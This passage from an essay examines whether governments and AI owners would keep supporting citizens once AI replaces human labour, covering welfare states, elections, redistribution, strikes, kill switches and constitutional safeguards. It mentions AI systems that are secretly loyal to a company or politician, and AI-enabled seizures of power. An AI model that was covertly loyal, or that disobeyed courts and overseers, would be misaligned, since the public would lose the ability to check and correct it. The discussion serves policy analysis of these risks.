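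Eibl and Hertog think Gulf rulers built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt. That supports Acemoglu and Robinson's theory and makes Oman a less reassuring example, since AI might remove such threats. But Oman's sultan defeated the main armed rebellion against him in the 1970s, and public services kept improving for decades afterwards. Rulers may keep paying because they value popularity, fear another revolt, or see that cutting benefits would start one.

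### Elections that no longer decide much

Citizens could keep their votes but lose their leverage. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, said she doesn't expect a country like the United States to abolish elections. She imagines small groups within the parties picking candidates with AI systems run by big technology companies, and those systems favouring people who approve of the companies. In this scenario nobody has a job, so the candidate who offers the largest benefits wins.

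Voters in this scenario are getting richer and are happy to go along while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Hadshar accepts that almost everybody, including some of today's elite, would lose from this and should want to prevent it. But she worries that people may not notice in time, particularly if they rely on biased AI systems to follow events.

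Her scenario conflicts with the simplest version of the intelligence curse, because politicians who still need votes have a reason to keep paying. People could live very well this way, but they would be in danger if the oligarchs later tired of the expense, since by then voters might have no way to resist.

von Knebel describes a similar outcome without real elections. Rulers might provide basic services to stay popular, as the Gulf states do, and he thinks such autocracies could be the most stable of all. For someone who mainly wants the poorest people to have food, medicine and warm houses, that might be acceptable. It would still leave their children's income to the judgement of the ruler's children.

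### Pensioners and disabled people

Rich countries already spend heavily on people whose work they don't need. Trammell and Ho point out that nearly all of these countries support the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly, and that such support need not end. Some of the best evidence of this support comes from Carvalho, who is much more pessimistic. Old-age poverty in the United States fell from 30% to 13% between 1967 and 2000, and he cites a study that attributes the whole fall to higher Social Security benefits. He also thinks governments can't dismantle the welfare state, though he considers it unaffordable in its present form.

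But American pensioners have more leverage than their lack of work suggests. They vote, and most paid into the system for decades. Younger people support their pensions partly because they have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. Disabled people who have never worked are a better test of whether governments would keep supporting people whose labour they don't need. But they have been a minority, and workers know that an accident could disable them too.

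If AI replaced all human labour, almost everybody would be in the pensioners' position, and the owners of the machines would have to support them without expecting to need support themselves. Pensions would be a poor guide to whether governments would keep sharing if the owners also controlled the weapons, but they could still be a good guide if elected governments controlled the police, the army and the AI that both used, because owners would then have to obey tax laws.

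### Cheaper redistribution

Trammell and Patel argue that replacing workers should make redistribution easier while democracy lasts. Governments now have to let people keep much of their earnings so that they go on working and starting businesses. A machine produces just as much if its owner pays 80% tax, although the owner may save less and so build fewer machines. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages, so they might accept heavy taxes on it.

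This reply assumes that voters still decide tax rates and that officials can enforce them. If the rich have some power to resist, cheaper redistribution could make them more determined to use it. In the imaginary village, a 40% tax costs each rich person $32,000 a year after the shared payment. If automation made a 90% tax practical, that tax would cost each of them $72,000, so they would gain more than twice as much from ending democracy.

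Owners of capital may tolerate democracy more easily if they can escape its taxes. Von Knebel cites the political scientist Carles Boix, who argues that elites had less to fear from poor voters when capital was mobile, because governments couldn't tax it heavily. A global agreement on capital taxes would therefore bring in more money but also give owners a stronger reason to fight it.

Economic growth would weaken this resistance. If machines made the village a hundred times richer, the two owners could double everyone else's income at a cost of less than 1% of their own. Drago and Laine reply that greed has no natural limit, and that people should worry about any arrangement in which they have no power. They are right that abundance does not guarantee sharing, but it makes a modest payment much easier to win than equal incomes.

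### The power to disrupt

People can also have power because they can cause damage. Trammell and Patel say "real power" may lie in being necessary for production or in being sufficient for destruction. AI might spread destructive power widely, for example by helping more people make biological weapons. They compare the economic power workers would lose to physical fitness. People once got fit by working, and those with desk jobs can go to the gym instead. Similarly, a society without workers could deliberately create other ways for citizens to make themselves heard.

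It is difficult to give people enough power to bargain but not enough to cause a catastrophe. A strike works because thousands of people have to agree to it and can end it the next day, whereas one angry person could release a virus that nobody could call back.

Ordinary weapons don't seem to protect democracy much. Von Knebel finds little correlation worldwide between an armed population and democratic government. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 but still needed NATO air support to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. Cheap autonomous drones might give citizens a better chance, but only if ordinary people could get drones and AI comparable to the government's, and the government couldn't identify the rebels before they acted.

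### Who keeps leverage when AI replaces only some work

If AI replaces only part of human work, the workers who are still needed keep their leverage and may gain more. American dockworkers struck in 2024 for a complete ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries. According to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, they didn't get the ban but won protection against fully automated equipment. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting after a strike of nearly five months in 2023. Both groups could stop work that their employers couldn't yet do without them.

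A translator whose customers have switched to software can't threaten a strike, and neither can a graduate whom nobody has hired. They depend on their votes and on the support of people who still have bargaining power. Nurses and electricians might support them out of sympathy or fear of losing their own jobs next, but they might use their bargaining power only for themselves. The dockworkers' agreement, for example, protects dockworkers but may make imported goods more expensive for everyone else.

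Governments in such an economy would still rely on wage taxes, so they would have reason to keep workers productive. They would also need soldiers, police and officials. Hadshar observes that anyone who wants to launch a coup or invade a country today needs many other people to cooperate. She adds that AI might strengthen the majority by making it easier for many people to organise.

The order in which AI takes over jobs could therefore matter a great deal. If it replaced office workers first and soldiers last, citizens would lose income well before they lost all their leverage. But if governments automated surveillance and policing first, people could lose much of their power to protest while most still had jobs.

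### Securing a share in advance

*Position* argues that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Carvalho gives another reason to act early. People don't yet know who will gain most, so anyone who might end up either rich or poor has a reason to agree to share.

But a later government can repeal an early law. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory implies that early action lasts longest when it gives the recipients power as well as money. If the poor villagers can vote, they can defend the tax that pays them. If they can't, the payments last only as long as the rich feel threatened. *Crisis without Collapse* adds constitutional social rights and automatic payments as ways to make such promises last.

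An amendment to the American constitution would be hard to repeal but equally hard to adopt, since both require the approval of two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. It would also have to protect the payment itself, which Alaska's constitution does not do. Courts also need officials and police to carry out their rulings. If AI did those jobs, the guarantee would hold only as far as the AI obeyed the courts.

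Hadshar therefore wants several branches of government to have the best AI systems, so that a court or legislature could keep up with a president. Auditors could also check whether a system was secretly loyal to a company or politician. She warns that some safeguards shift power rather than limit it. For example, closer government supervision of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for a president to do so.

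Carvalho would also choose some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose many of its officials. Party insiders and their AI systems couldn't hand-pick these members, which would help against the kind of control Hadshar describes. But members chosen by lot would probably know less about legislation than elected ones, and lobbyists could still approach them once they took office.

Spreading ownership could make democracy safer. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model of coups, voters choose no redistribution if everyone owns the same amount, so nobody gains by overthrowing the government to escape taxes. But owners who see such a reform coming may back a coup before it takes effect. Acemoglu and Robinson give Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973 as examples. Distributing shares in AI companies gradually and early, while the companies' owners still need workers, customers and soldiers,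 would therefore be safer.

Shares are only legal claims, so a government that no longer feared its citizens could cancel them. Trammell and Ho imagine kill switches that would let citizens shut down their own machines whatever the law said. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also discusses how to give people leverage like workers' power to withhold their labour.

Switches that let people turn off machines would work best if the economy depended on those machines. One person switching off a delivery robot would achieve little, but a million people shutting down power stations could force a government to negotiate. Such a shutdown could also kill hospital patients, and a hostile country might try to take over the switches.

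The owners could get round the scheme by building more machines without switches. Suppose half of all machines had switches, the total grew by 20% a year and none of the new ones had them. After ten years, citizens could shut down only about 8% of the machines. A government would have to make sure that new machines had switches and that nobody secretly disconnected the old ones. Citizens would need to win these rules, and set up inspectors they could trust, before they lost the power to strike.
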